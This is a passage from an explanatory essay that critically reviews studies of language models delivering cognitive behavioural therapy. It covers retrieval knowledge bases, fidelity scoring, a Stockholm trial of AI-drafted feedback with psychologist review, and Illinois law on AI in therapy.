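
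They then repeated the test with a knowledge base containing books on CBT techniques and "a small portion" of the dialogues they had collected from the internet. The table gives three of the nine scores, first without the knowledge base and then with it.

| Model | Input | Word overlap (METEOR) | Fluency (BartScore) | Questioning (PQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | One message | 0.082 → 0.161 | −4.31 → −4.48 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
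| ChatGPT | Five rounds | 0.086 → 0.191 | −4.28 → −4.42 | 0.48 → 0.61 |
| ERNIE Bot | One message | 0.049 → 0.131 | −4.26 → −4.45 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| ERNIE Bot | Five rounds | 0.132 → 0.129 | −4.17 → −4.43 | 0.61 → 0.29 |
| iFlytek Spark | One message | 0.073 → 0.103 | −4.34 → −4.07 | 0.15 → 0.20 |
| iFlytek Spark | Five rounds | 0.127 → 0.113 | −4.24 → −4.31 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Zhipu GLM | One message | 0.071 → 0.023 | −4.35 → −4.32 | 0.21 → 0.15 |
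| Zhipu GLM | Five rounds | 0.039 → 0.024 | −4.30 → −4.28 | 0.12 → 0.12 |

ChatGPT gained the most from the knowledge base. Its word overlap roughly doubled in both conditions and its similarity of meaning rose, though its fluency fell. Zhipu GLM's word overlap fell in both conditions. Across the eight comparisons, METEOR scores rose in four and fell in four.

Shen and colleagues suggest that fluency fell with single messages because the extra information made replies wordier and less coherent. That explanation fits the results for ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, but the other two models became slightly more fluent with single messages.

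ERNIE Bot had been the best of the four over five rounds, but it lost most of that lead when it had the books. Its questioning score fell by about half, from 0.61 to 0.29. Shen and colleagues don't give a score for the human therapists, so we can't be certain that this took the model further from them. But in the counselling conversations that Kim and colleagues used, questions made up 51 per cent of the therapists' replies, which is closer to 0.61 than to 0.29.

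This fall is easy to overlook because Shen and colleagues' summary table of questioning scores almost certainly contains an error. Its scores with the knowledge base are copies of those without it, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the books appear to have changed nothing. The percentages discussed beside the table match the fuller tables, which are the source of the figures given above. Shen and colleagues also say that questioning "declined slightly" over several turns, but they are comparing only the two conditions that used the knowledge base, which leaves out the much larger change from 0.61.

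### The client who leaves the dishes

One exchange helps explain the scores. A client says they try to shower at least once a day but often don't finish other chores, and have dirty plates at home. The therapist says it makes sense not to have the energy, then asks what else the client used to do often and now rarely does. This is a good question because depressed people tend to drop activities one after another, and behavioural activation starts from the activities they have dropped.

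The table summarises what the models wrote from the client's message alone.

| Model | Without the knowledge base | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Asks why showering is manageable and the other chores aren't, and what the difference is | Tells the client that their difficulty is with emotional problems, not chores, and that they will panic |
| ERNIE Bot | Suggests help from family or a cleaner | Suggests a list of chores, divided into very small steps |
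| iFlytek Spark | Recommends better time management and tells the client not to be too hard on themselves | Guesses at tiredness or low motivation, then recommends meditation, deep breathing or counselling |
| Zhipu GLM | Recommends a balance between chores and self-care | Refers to "the documentation you provided" and recommends a counsellor |

ERNIE Bot's reply probably improved, since dividing a task into small steps is a standard CBT technique and costs the client less than hiring a cleaner. ChatGPT's reply got worse. It had asked a question that a therapist might well ask, but with the books it contradicted the client and predicted a panic that the client hadn't mentioned. Zhipu GLM seems to have treated the retrieved passages as something the client had sent, which would confuse a person who had only mentioned some dirty plates.

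With five rounds of dialogue and the books, ChatGPT wrote a much shorter reply: "These things are accumulating. So what else is there?" This is close to the therapist's question and sounds like speech, but it lacks the therapist's sympathy. ERNIE Bot did better without the books. It praised the client's effort and asked whether they had looked for enjoyable or relaxing activities, which is good behavioural activation, whereas with the books it recommended household gadgets. A textbook page is mostly explanation and advice, so a model given one just before replying may tend to explain and advise. That could account for the fall in ERNIE Bot's questioning, though one exchange can't prove it.

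Shen and colleagues judge the replies generated with the knowledge base to be more concise, more realistic and closer to a therapist's style. That seems right for ChatGPT over several rounds of dialogue. It is harder to accept for single messages, where ChatGPT's average overlap score also doubled.

### Transcripts in the knowledge base

Shen and colleagues do not say whether any of the test dialogues were also in the knowledge base. If any were, the program could have retrieved the therapist's actual answer and put it in the prompt, letting the model score well by copying it.

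Copying can't have been very common, because even the best METEOR score was 0.19, and Zhipu GLM had the same base and did worse. But even infrequent copying could matter. If a model scored 0.08 on most turns and 0.9 on the one turn in ten where it found the answer, its average would be 0.16, which is about what ChatGPT scored.

Transcripts from other sessions could also raise the scores, in a more legitimate way. Therapists in these recordings often say "right", "well" and "yeah". After the researchers added the knowledge base, "yeah", "right" and "you know" became common in several models' replies. Replies with these phrases will share more words with a therapist's without using any more CBT. Shen and colleagues also found terms such as "automatic thought" and "exposure therapy" in the new replies. These must come partly from the books, but a client may not want to hear such jargon.

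Two runs of the test would easily separate these explanations, one with only the books and one with only dialogues from sessions outside the test.

The knowledge base also did not correct the models' excessive cheerfulness. Software rated the emotional tone of the models' replies as more positive than the therapists', with many replies at the very top of the scale, and the replies remained very positive when the models used the knowledge base. Shen and colleagues consider this helpful to patients, but it is more of a problem in CBT, where a therapist who is testing a belief should stay neutral until they have the evidence.

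### A test with guidelines only

Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, avoided the problem of transcripts in the knowledge base by using 26 short tutorials instead. In these, therapists explain tasks such as setting goals and checking a client's mood. The program retrieved the three most relevant tutorials for each reply. They tested models on 17 role-played sessions from the YouTube channels of licensed professionals, with actors as the clients.

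The tutorials made almost no difference to how closely the generated dialogue resembled the therapists'. GPT-4o-mini's METEOR score rose from 16.64 to 17.10 out of 100, and its BERTScore from 85.77 to 85.82. Every model in the study had a BERTScore between 83 and 86, so this measure barely distinguishes them.

GPT-4o also scored the dialogues on six CTRS items: understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, guided discovery, focus and strategy. The table shows the scores for two of these items and the average of all six, first without the tutorials and then with them.

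| Model | Collaboration | Strategy | Average of six items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.24 → 2.82 | 2.12 → 2.12 | 2.82 → 2.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.12 → 2.00 | 2.12 → 2.00 | 2.43 → 1.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.82 → 2.35 | 2.71 → 2.12 | 3.24 → 2.79 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.12 → 2.00 | 1.88 → 1.76 | 2.31 → 2.08 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.24 → 2.00 | 2.35 → 2.00 | 3.08 → 2.41 |
| Human therapists | 3.18 | 3.29 | 3.61 |

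GPT-4o-mini did better on collaboration, guided discovery and focus, slightly worse on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, and the same on strategy. The gain in collaboration is smaller than it looks, at ten points in total across 17 sessions.

The four smaller models did worse on all six items when given the CBT tutorials. Bedi and colleagues conclude that retrieval brings "limited improvement" because models already have enough knowledge of CBT. These scores suggest that conclusion overstates the benefit of retrieval. Prior knowledge would explain why the tutorials didn't help, but not why four models did worse with them.

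A likely reason is that the models with tutorials received less of the conversation. A model without tutorials received the session so far, while a model with them received only the last three turns, according to the algorithm in Bedi and colleagues' paper. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the prompt as containing the conversation history. An average session had 39 turns. A therapist who knew only the last three would struggle to show understanding or follow a strategy, even with tutorials to consult.

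GPT-4o-mini had the same restriction and still improved a little, so it may be better at using the tutorials, or at ignoring them when they don't fit. The smaller models may also have mixed up the tutorials with the client's story. In one session, a client has been too busy with exams to eat. With tutorials, Mistral's response includes a question about what might make it difficult to talk to the client's father that week, and Qwen's refers to conflict with the family over the holidays. Neither subject comes up in the part of the conversation that Bedi and colleagues print. They might come from a slightly earlier turn, or from a tutorial about somebody else.

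Two more conditions would settle this: the last three turns without tutorials, and the full history with tutorials. The second would be easy to run. The 26 tutorials average 127 words, or about 3,300 in total, so a developer could put them all into GPT-4o-mini's prompt with the complete session and skip retrieval.

Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that the study is also small, that no expert scored the dialogues, and that four of the five models have only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. They found faults that the tutorials were unlikely to fix. The models often began by agreeing ("Absolutely, your feelings and decisions should be what matter most"), wrote much longer replies than the therapists did, and asked about feelings at almost every opportunity. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 2 for exploring the client's feelings, while the therapists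 scored 0.91. The therapists scored only 0.19 for showing that they had understood those feelings, but no model scored above 0.02.

### Exam knowledge and its use

*Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, by Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, starts from the gap between knowing CBT and applying it. The researchers gave four models the exam questions that Zhang and colleagues had compiled for CBT-BENCH. Scores ranged from 75 per cent for Mistral to 96 per cent for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. In a preliminary study, experts then rated the models' replies to clients, and DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest, at 3.53 out of 5. Two thirds of its replies validated the client's feelings, but only 7 per cent used Socratic questioning.

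The comparison behind this reversal wasn't quite fair. The top-rated model, Gemma 3, wrote three possible replies each time and chose one, while DeepSeek-R1 reasoned step by step towards a single reply. Only the difference between these two models was significant.

For the main study, Sinha and colleagues built a system that gives a model several kinds of help before it replies. GPT-4o-mini first separates the client's thoughts from the events and feelings around them. The program then retrieves the five closest entries from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, and another model checks whether the client's words support or contradict each entry. This check is a sensible addition to ordinary retrieval, which can return text that is relevant to the subject but wrong about the client.

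The model then writes three candidate replies. One validates the client's feelings, one asks a Socratic question, and one offers another perspective. The model scores all three and sends the client the highest-scoring one. The researchers ran this for 14 cases of ten turns each, with GPT-4o-mini playing the client. Eight reviewers, from a clinical psychology professor to people working in industry, read one conversation from each model. The table shows how often each model chose each strategy in its 140 turns, and how often the reviewers would have kept that choice.

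| Model | Exam score | Validation | Socratic question | Other perspective | Reviewers kept the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 90 | 36 | 14 | 22.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.5% | 30 | 109 | 1 | 57.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.9% | 115 | 25 | 0 | 47.5% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that all the models remain biased towards validation. The counts of the models' labelled strategies support this for Mistral and GPT-OSS, but Gemma 3 labelled its strategy as questioning in 109 of 140 turns. Reviewers, however, found strong validation more often than strong questioning in Gemma 3's replies, and the opposite in GPT-OSS's. A model's label for its strategy is evidently a poor guide to what a reader will notice, although one conversation per model may not be typical.

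The reviewers also disagreed about which of the three replies was best. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.02 and 0.12, hardly better than chance, so a score for choosing the best reply has the same weakness as a score for labelling distortions.

#### How far did the guidance move the models?

To find out whether their system changed what the models did, Sinha and colleagues devised a measure they call Protocol Leverage Force. It compares the guided reply with the one the same model would have written without guidance:

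leverage = weight × shift² ÷ (distance + allowance)

The weight is how strongly the model favoured the strategy it chose. The shift is how much closer the guided reply is to the client's message than the unguided one, measured with the same kind of encoding that retrieval uses. The distance is how far the guided reply is from the model's usual replies, and the allowance covers small differences caused by rewording the prompt. Average leverage was 1.26 per cent for Mistral, 1.18 for Gemma 3 and 1.34 for GPT-OSS. The researchers take these figures to mean that guidance changes a model's replies slightly but can't override its usual way of responding.

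The percentages are easy to misread as the share of behaviour that changed. Leverage is calculated from the square of the shift, which makes small shifts look tiny. With a weight of 1 and a bottom line of 0.5, a shift of 0.08 gives a leverage of 1.28 per cent, and a shift of 0.16 gives 5.12 per cent. Squaring also removes the direction, so a reply that moves away from the client's words counts as much as one that moves towards them.

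An example from the study suggests that guidance can improve a reply even when leverage is low, in this case 1.65 per cent. A client says they are the best employee their company has ever had and asks how they could be wrong about their coworkers. Without guidance, Gemma 3 praises the client's confidence and then suggests that their perspective may be distorting how they see things. With guidance, it asks whether they can remember any feedback that suggested room for improvement. The guided reply is decent CBT rather than poor CBT because it looks for evidence instead of lecturing the client.

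Similarity to the client's words is a strange target, since the easiest way to achieve it is to repeat them. When Mistral chose a Socratic question, its reply typically moved further from the client's message. On a related measure of how closely two speakers' language matches, all three models matched their simulated clients better than human therapists matched theirs in the recorded role-plays. The researchers suggest that validation produces the match and that human therapists ask more questions, and they sensibly don't conclude that the models were better therapists.

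We therefore can't use this measure to determine how much the guidance helped. The study also can't separate the effect of the clinical vocabulary from that of writing three replies and choosing one. Writing and choosing among replies seems more likely to have mattered, because SNOMED CT has terms for low mood but no advice on what to say about it.

### Telling a model what to do next

A textbook passage describes a technique, but the model must still decide when to use it. *Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps with that decision by having a model choose one of eight strategies, such as listening, guidance or cognitive reframing, before writing a reply to fit. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this raised BLEU from 9.1 to 13.2, while adding general knowledge about causes and effects raised it only to 9.2. With GPT-4o-mini, choosing a strategy raised the score from 5.7 to 7.3,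 while the added knowledge lowered it to 5.4.

This is some evidence that direction helps more than information, but the information was common sense, not CBT. The "correct" replies also came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote all 9,688 conversations in the dataset by playing both counsellor and client, with the eight strategies in its instructions. Naming a strategy therefore brings a model's replies closer to Gemini's. Gemini may also have scored higher than the other untrained models because its replies were compared with its own writing.

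One of the examples is more persuasive than the scores. Without a strategy, the model asks a client in a single turn what evidence supports a belief and how they might reframe it. With the strategy "guidance", it asks only about the reasoning behind the feeling, which gives the client a chance to think before reframing comes up.

Untrained models in this study tended to choose reframing and new thoughts too early, whereas two of Sinha and colleagues' three models chose validation. Kim and colleagues' unprompted model almost immediately told a simulated patient who washed their hands 20 times each morning that this was OCD. The list of options a model gets probably affects which of these habits appears, but in each case the model responds before it has found out enough. A book on CBT would advise it to ask questions first, and much of its training text presumably did too.

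*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model less to decide. It divides the first session of CBT into 11 stages, from greeting to feedback. After each of the client's replies, a program checks whether the client has met the stage's goal, and moves on if they have or if the stage has used up its turns. Otherwise a separate model, trained by trial and error, picks one of seven intentions, such as clarifying or identifying feelings, and the language model puts it into words. DeepSAGE drew more engagement and openness from its clients than a chatbot that retrieved CBT material but had no stages, one of six systems it was compared with.

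However, the clients were simulated, and the study measured openness by counting first-person pronouns and mentions of topics such as family and work. DeepSAGE had been rewarded in training for producing these, which gave it an advantage over the retrieval chatbot. Its developers reasonably claim better control of the dialogue, not clinical effectiveness.

### Why sounding like a therapist isn't enough

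Scores for therapy skills seem more relevant than word overlap, but they can mislead in the same way. GPT-4o gave the conversations that Gemini generated for *Steering the Compass* an average of 5.75 out of 6 on six CTRS items, and two psychology postgraduates gave a sample of them nearly the same score. In Bedi and colleagues' study, which took its scoring method from the same earlier paper as *Steering the Compass*, GPT-4o gave licensed professionals 3.61 on the same six items.

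Gemini's imaginary counsellor probably outscored professionals demonstrating their own work because its conversations read like a textbook, not because it is that much better at counselling. The counsellor never loses track of the conversation, and the client, played by the same model, reaches the new thought when expected. Real speech is full of fragments. At one point in Bedi and colleagues' transcripts, the therapist says only, "It's difficult to get through." That may have been exactly the right thing to say, but it gives a judge little to reward.

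Fidelity means carrying out a treatment's techniques correctly, so testing it requires someone to check each technique against what the client needed. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, which appears to be a fuller report of the test of Cady, experts rated 14 components of the session from 0 to 6. The average was 4.03, and 13 components were satisfactory. The chatbot was weaker where it had to use judgement, such as checking whether a plan suited the client. When one simulated client kept doubting that the treatment would work, the chatbot answered each doubt, and each answer might have been plausible, but it couldn't get back to the session.

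Plausibility has even less to do with safety. If a woman writes that her husband will hit her, the program could retrieve a good passage on fortune telling, the CBT term for predicting bad outcomes without enough evidence, and the model could follow it with a well-formed Socratic question. The reply would treat what may be a real danger as a distorted thought, and the respectable source would make that mistake more convincing.

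There is hardly any evidence on whether knowledge bases help people get better. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found no difference between "retrieval-based" and generative chatbots in their effect on depression. But "retrieval-based" usually describes older chatbots that pick a prewritten reply, so the result probably isn't about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

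### What a knowledge base can still do

A knowledge base is more useful for limiting what a chatbot says than for making it better at therapy. *The PDC30 Chatbot* describes a GPT-4o chatbot for people who care for a relative with dementia. Its knowledge base is a single guidebook, adapted from a programme that had reduced carers' depression in earlier studies. The chatbot cites its sources so that carers can read further, and it declines questions unrelated to dementia or caregiving. People can check one guidebook for errors, but not everything a model has learned. The same approach would suit the educational part of a reframing tool, such as its definitions of distortions.

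Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in the generative version of Woebot. The program retrieves an answer from the company's library, and the language model fills in only what the library doesn't cover. Filters check both the user's messages and the program's replies. Ana, a chatbot for dementia carers in Peru, rephrases expert-verified material when it finds a good enough match and otherwise lets the model respond more freely. Ana's approach is more flexible but gives the least protection for unusual questions, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

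Retrieval can also supply verified facts, such as helpline numbers, that a model shouldn't produce from memory. *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* describes a program with separate stores for CBT (34 session transcripts and a therapist's guide), emotional support, and British and Chinese helplines. But the program has to detect when someone needs a helpline, which HopeBot failed to do in an earlier test.

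TeaBot, a restructuring chatbot that Nazarova and Arai built on GPT-3 in 2023, goes furthest in using the model's uncertainty. A classifier identifies the distortion in a thought. The program then retrieves material for Socratic questions suited to that distortion, and a second model writes the reply. If the classifier's confidence is below a set threshold, TeaBot abstains. This makes sense because, if the classifier chose the wrong distortion, the program would retrieve good questions for that distortion, and the conversation would look competent without addressing the user's actual one.

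How reliably the classifier abstains depends on its training data. Psychology students collected its 240 training examples of distortions from CBT literature, and a licensed psychologist checked them. Unless the training also included plenty of accurate thoughts, the classifier would have learned to tell distortions apart but not to recognize when a thought contains none. It would then be likely to label an accurate thought as a distortion with high confidence instead of abstaining.

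If the threshold is too low, TeaBot will hardly ever abstain, but if it is too high, people who have just written down something painful will keep being told that the program can't help. Nazarova and Arai ran an eight-week randomised trial with university students in Kyrgyzstan, but a trial of the whole chatbot can't show what abstaining contributes. A developer could test that separately by giving the classifier a mixture of distorted thoughts, accurate ones and descriptions of real danger, then counting how often it abstains on each.

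## How can a model help while a person stays in charge?

A therapist can use a model and still decide what the client receives. With Therabot, staff read replies only after the program had sent them, so they could correct a mistake but not prevent it. A therapist who reads each draft first can catch mistakes before the client sees them. But reading drafts takes time, and therapists' lack of time is the main reason for wanting a model's help.

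### A gradual path

Stade and colleagues propose introducing models into therapy in the order of their three levels of autonomy. They illustrate the levels with CBT for insomnia, in which patients keep a sleep diary and follow a prescribed sleep schedule.

| Stage | In a car | In CBT for insomnia | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Automatic emergency braking | The model collects last week's sleep diary from the patient | Supervising the model gives the therapist extra work |
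| Collaborative | Adaptive cruise control, with a driver watching | The model summarises the diary and drafts a sleep schedule, which the therapist checks and adapts | The drafts need so much correction that they save little time, or a busy therapist doesn't check them |
| Fully autonomous | A self-driving car | The model delivers the whole course | The model misses a suicide risk or gives harmful care |

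Some treatments may move along this path faster than others, and Stade and colleagues expect CBT for insomnia and exposure for a specific phobia to be ready relatively early. One of their harder cases is a person with post-traumatic stress disorder who is afraid to leave the house. The usual treatment is to practise going out, but this person lives in a high-crime neighbourhood, so some of the fear is sensible. Stade and colleagues also doubt whether full automation is the right goal, partly because it isn't clear who would be responsible if a patient were injured.

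Internet-based CBT is a good place to try the collaborative stage because the therapist's support already consists largely of written messages. Researchers can change who writes them without changing the rest of the treatment.

### The Stockholm trial

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, did this with a nine-week course for people who fear being judged or embarrassed by others. The course includes cognitive restructuring, exposure to feared situations and practice in focusing less on oneself. Participants do homework for each module and get written comments on it about once a week. According to Stockholm University's *The CHAI Study*, the feedback takes a therapist about 15 minutes per patient each week, which limits how many people can have the treatment.

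The researchers randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. They told some participants the truth about who was writing their feedback and deliberately misled others. All had consented beforehand to possibly being misled. At the end, those who had received feedback rated how sure they were that a human had written it.

| Who wrote the feedback | What the researchers told participants | People | Participants' guess (0 = certainly AI, 100 = certainly human) |
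|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| Therapist | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| Therapist | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| Nobody (course only) | | 44 | |
| Nobody (waiting list) | | 43 | |

OpenAI models, mostly GPT-5.1, wrote the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist read every message before the participant received it. Ten of the 13 therapists in the other groups were students in their last term of clinical training. The trial therefore compared a model checked by a licensed psychologist with therapists who were mostly trainees.

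The main measure was the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 68.

| | AI feedback | Therapist feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 88 |
| Average score at the start | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| People who completed the final questionnaire | 48 | 48 |
| Their average final score | 28.2 | 24.2 |

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) gives the final score in the therapist groups as about 26, which makes the results look closer than in the paper. The average across all four feedback groups was 26.2, so the university may have used that figure by mistake.

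The gap of four points somewhat exaggerates the therapists' advantage. The people who stayed to the end in the therapists' groups had less anxiety to begin with, with an average starting score of about 38. In the paper's main analysis, which also includes the weekly scores of people who dropped out, the difference was 1.15 points in the therapists' favour. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.62 points in the AI's favour to 5.91 in the therapists'.

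The course itself seems to have worked well. People who took it, with or without feedback, scored 13.64 points lower at the end than people on the waiting list. Comparing them with a waiting list probably inflates the difference, but even half of it would be a substantial improvement.

### Why finding no difference doesn't prove equivalence

The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), lists the trial's aim as showing non-inferiority, meaning that a new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than an agreed margin. The margin was 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points on the questionnaire. The interval includes disadvantages for the AI of up to 5.91 points, so the researchers did not establish non-inferiority, as they acknowledge in the paper.

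A small trial can find no significant difference between AI feedback and a therapist's even if a real difference exists. With ten people in each group, the confidence interval would be so wide that AI feedback could be much worse without the difference reaching significance. A smaller trial also makes non-inferiority harder to establish.

The Stockholm researchers planned to recruit 480 people, which would have given them a better than 85 per cent chance of showing non-inferiority if the two kinds of feedback were equally good. They stopped at 263, which reduced that chance to between 50 and 60 per cent. About 45 per cent of the people in the feedback groups also didn't complete the final questionnaire.

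From their data, Hlynsson and colleagues also calculated a 79 per cent probability that the two kinds of feedback are within 3.32 points of each other, a 17 per cent probability that AI feedback is worse by more than that, and a 4 per cent probability that it is better by more than that. These odds are encouraging for a larger trial, but a one in six chance that AI feedback is meaningfully worse is too high to call the two equivalent.

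Even a trial with 480 participants might not have shown whether AI or therapists give better feedback. People who took the course without any feedback finished with an average score of 24.4, about as good as the score with a therapist. If feedback makes no difference, good and bad feedback will produce the same results.

The researchers had expected feedback to improve scores by 0.46 standard deviations, or about five points. Instead, they estimated that scores were 0.96 points worse with feedback, and the largest benefit within the confidence interval was 4.69 points. This agrees with the trial by So and colleagues, in which automated feedback kept people working but didn't improve their depression. However, only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire, and they may have been those who needed help least. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis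 in which human guidance did slightly better than automated guidance.

The researchers registered the trial in April 2026, about seven months after recruitment began. They say they set the margin in advance, but the public register can't confirm that. Carlbring has also received fees from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback. Neither fact explains the results, but both are good reasons for another team to repeat the trial.

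### Does it matter who people think is writing?

Before the course, 74 per cent of people rated the treatment as more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback. Yet the final scores of participants told a human was writing and those told it was an AI differed by only 0.73 points, and the first group did slightly worse, if anything. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the barrier to using AI in these courses may lie more in people's expectations than in the results.

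But the deception only partly worked. Participants who were told that their AI feedback came from a human rated its source 34.8 out of 100 on average, which means they leaned towards thinking it was an AI. The trial is therefore a weak test of whether believing that a therapist is writing helps. People who were told that their feedback came from an AI didn't do noticeably worse. That finding is more useful, because a real service would have to tell its users that they were getting AI feedback.

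### What did the psychologist's check achieve?

The psychologist who reviewed the AI's messages never changed one. The drafts may all have been good, or checking them may have become a formality. Nobody received unchecked messages, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

One message a week for 88 people over nine weeks is at most about 800 messages. Staff corrected roughly one in 2,100 of Therabot's replies. If the Stockholm model made mistakes at the same rate, 800 messages would more likely than not contain none. The record of unchanged messages is therefore a good sign, but it doesn't show that a service with 100,000 patients could do without the psychologist.

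A service could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a draft with a deliberate error, such as praising a patient for avoiding a party, and counting how many errors they catch. These tests would also show whether reviewers become less careful after several hundred good drafts. The service would have to block the faulty drafts from reaching patients.

The check was also limited to what the AI wrote. The researchers excluded people at significant risk of suicide, but 11 participants, about 10 per cent of those who answered, reported suicidal thoughts in a final questionnaire about negative effects. No serious harms were attributed to the treatment. Still, screening people at the start doesn't remove the need for someone to read what they write later. Carlbring told the university that the study "did not test AI operating entirely on its own".

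### Polished drafts that don't challenge enough

A reviewer is most likely to catch an obvious mistake. A reply that is kind, correct and not very useful is harder to reject.

In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues asked 54 psychologists and doctors to rate replies to five invented patient messages in an internet-based CBT course. The patients had functional somatic disorder, persistent physical symptoms that other conditions don't explain better. Each message had one reply from a therapist and one from Llama 3.1 70B, and the raters didn't know which was which.

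| Quality (1 to 5) | Model | Therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Follows the treatment | 4.13 | 4.13 |

The scores are very close, but raters described the two sets of replies differently. They called the model's replies well written and structured, but also generic, impersonal and sometimes too sympathetic. Some thought the model's advice challenged patients too little and could encourage them to keep avoiding things. Raters found the therapists' replies untidy, but more personal and concrete about what the patient should do differently.

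Only 30 of the 54 raters wrote comments, and people may be more likely to comment when something bothers them. Lamm and colleagues suggest that a single question about "quality" may be too crude to detect these faults. The study used only five messages, so it gives a good idea of what clinicians thought of these ten replies but only a rough idea of how the model would do with other patients. The therapists wrote in Danish, and translation may have made their replies less fluent. The model dates from 2024, and the researchers used its first reply to each message.

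Challenge is an important part of restructuring. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that therapists validate people but also have to point out unhealthy thoughts and help them find better options. Suppose the person waiting to hear from Ruth writes, "I was going to ring her, but I felt too anxious." A reply that calls this understandable and recommends a quiet evening contains no error for a reviewer to correct, but it helps the person avoid the one step that could settle the question. A reviewer would need to look for what the reply leaves out as well as for errors.

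It isn't clear how much time drafts save either. The therapists in this study took a median of 18 minutes to write each reply, which leaves plenty of time to save, but Lamm and colleagues cite a study of drafted messages elsewhere in medicine that found no reduction in time per message. They also worry that therapists who mostly approve drafts may gradually lose the ability to write their own. They suggest letting therapists instruct the model, so that therapists have to decide what the patient needs before seeing a draft. An instruction such as "Ask why she didn't ring, then help her plan a two-minute call" would probably produce a better draft than the patient's message alone.

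### A chatbot between group sessions

A model can also talk to clients directly while a therapist runs the treatment. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, by Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, students with mild to moderate anxiety or depression attended four weekly group sessions at a Romanian university. Between sessions they could use a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with instructions based on the same treatment. The second session taught students to identify and change distorted thoughts, so the chatbot could help them practise this at home.

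Students could share a conversation with their therapist or flag it as inappropriate, and any flagged conversation would go to the therapist automatically. Of the 19 students who started the programme, 17 completed it. Their average anxiety score fell from 10.18 to 7.18 on a scale from 0 to 21, and their well-being improved. Depression and social anxiety did not change significantly. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the chatbot, the group or the passing of time.

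Tulbure and colleagues describe use of the chatbot as substantial because the median student was active on 23 days. But the median number of messages over the whole period was 15, so many of these active days probably involved no messages.

The therapists could supervise the chatbot in principle, but they saw very little of what it did for most students. At least half the students never shared a conversation, and one student shared 26 of the roughly 31 that therapists received. Nobody flagged anything, but a reply that encourages avoidance may feel pleasant, so a student would have no reason to flag it.

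Students valued being able to write to the chatbot late at night, and some found it easier to open up to than a group of strangers. Others stopped using it because its replies were impersonal or repetitive, with frequent advice to breathe. Several said the group had helped them more. One simple improvement would be to have the chatbot write a short summary for the therapist before each session, which the student could edit and would have to agree to share. The therapist could then ask, for example, about a thought that had come up four times that week.

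Human involvement doesn't always improve results. *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms*, a review of 16 studies, found no clear difference between the five in which people added support and the rest. The studies varied widely, and the review didn't combine their results statistically. But the case for keeping a therapist in charge depends more on rare dangers and responsibility for the client than on average symptom scores, and lawmakers have tended to take the same view.

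### What Illinois allows and forbids

In August 2025, Illinois enacted one of the first American laws on AI in therapy. *Public Act 104-0054* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public, and lets them use AI for a limited set of tasks.

| Use of AI by a licensed professional | Position in Illinois |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, reminders and billing | Allowed |
| Preparing therapy notes | Allowed; if AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first consent in writing |
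| Tracking progress in anonymised data | Allowed, if the professional reviews the results |
| Generating treatment plans or recommendations | Forbidden unless the professional reviews and approves them |
| Making independent decisions about treatment | Forbidden |
| Therapeutic communication directly with clients | Forbidden |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

The professional remains fully responsible for whatever the system produces. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

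"Therapeutic communication" has a very broad definition. In a clinical or professional setting, it includes reflecting a client's thoughts, suggesting strategies and "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". The chatbot Tulbure and colleagues gave their students would almost certainly meet this definition, so a licensed therapist in Illinois could not offer the same arrangement.

It is harder to say whether the Stockholm arrangement would be legal there, because a regulator could reasonably read the law either way. A psychologist approved each message, so the AI didn't interact directly with patients, and the law allows AI to generate recommendations that a professional approves. But the law also limits AI to administrative tasks and "supplementary support", which it defines as excluding therapeutic communication. Drafting feedback on a patient's fears looks like part of that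 communication, even if a psychologist sends it.

The ban on detecting mental states may also make it harder to keep patients safe. A therapist might want software that finds messages about suicide among hundreds of thought records. Read literally, the law seems to forbid this, since having suicidal thoughts is a mental state. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that, and an explicit exception for safety alerts would remove the doubt.

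The law has an exception for publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". A website that takes people through a thought record and says it isn't therapy would probably qualify. Oddly, the website can offer a model's suggestions to anyone without supervision, but a therapist who gives clients the same tool and reads what they write may be breaking the law.

### Other laws

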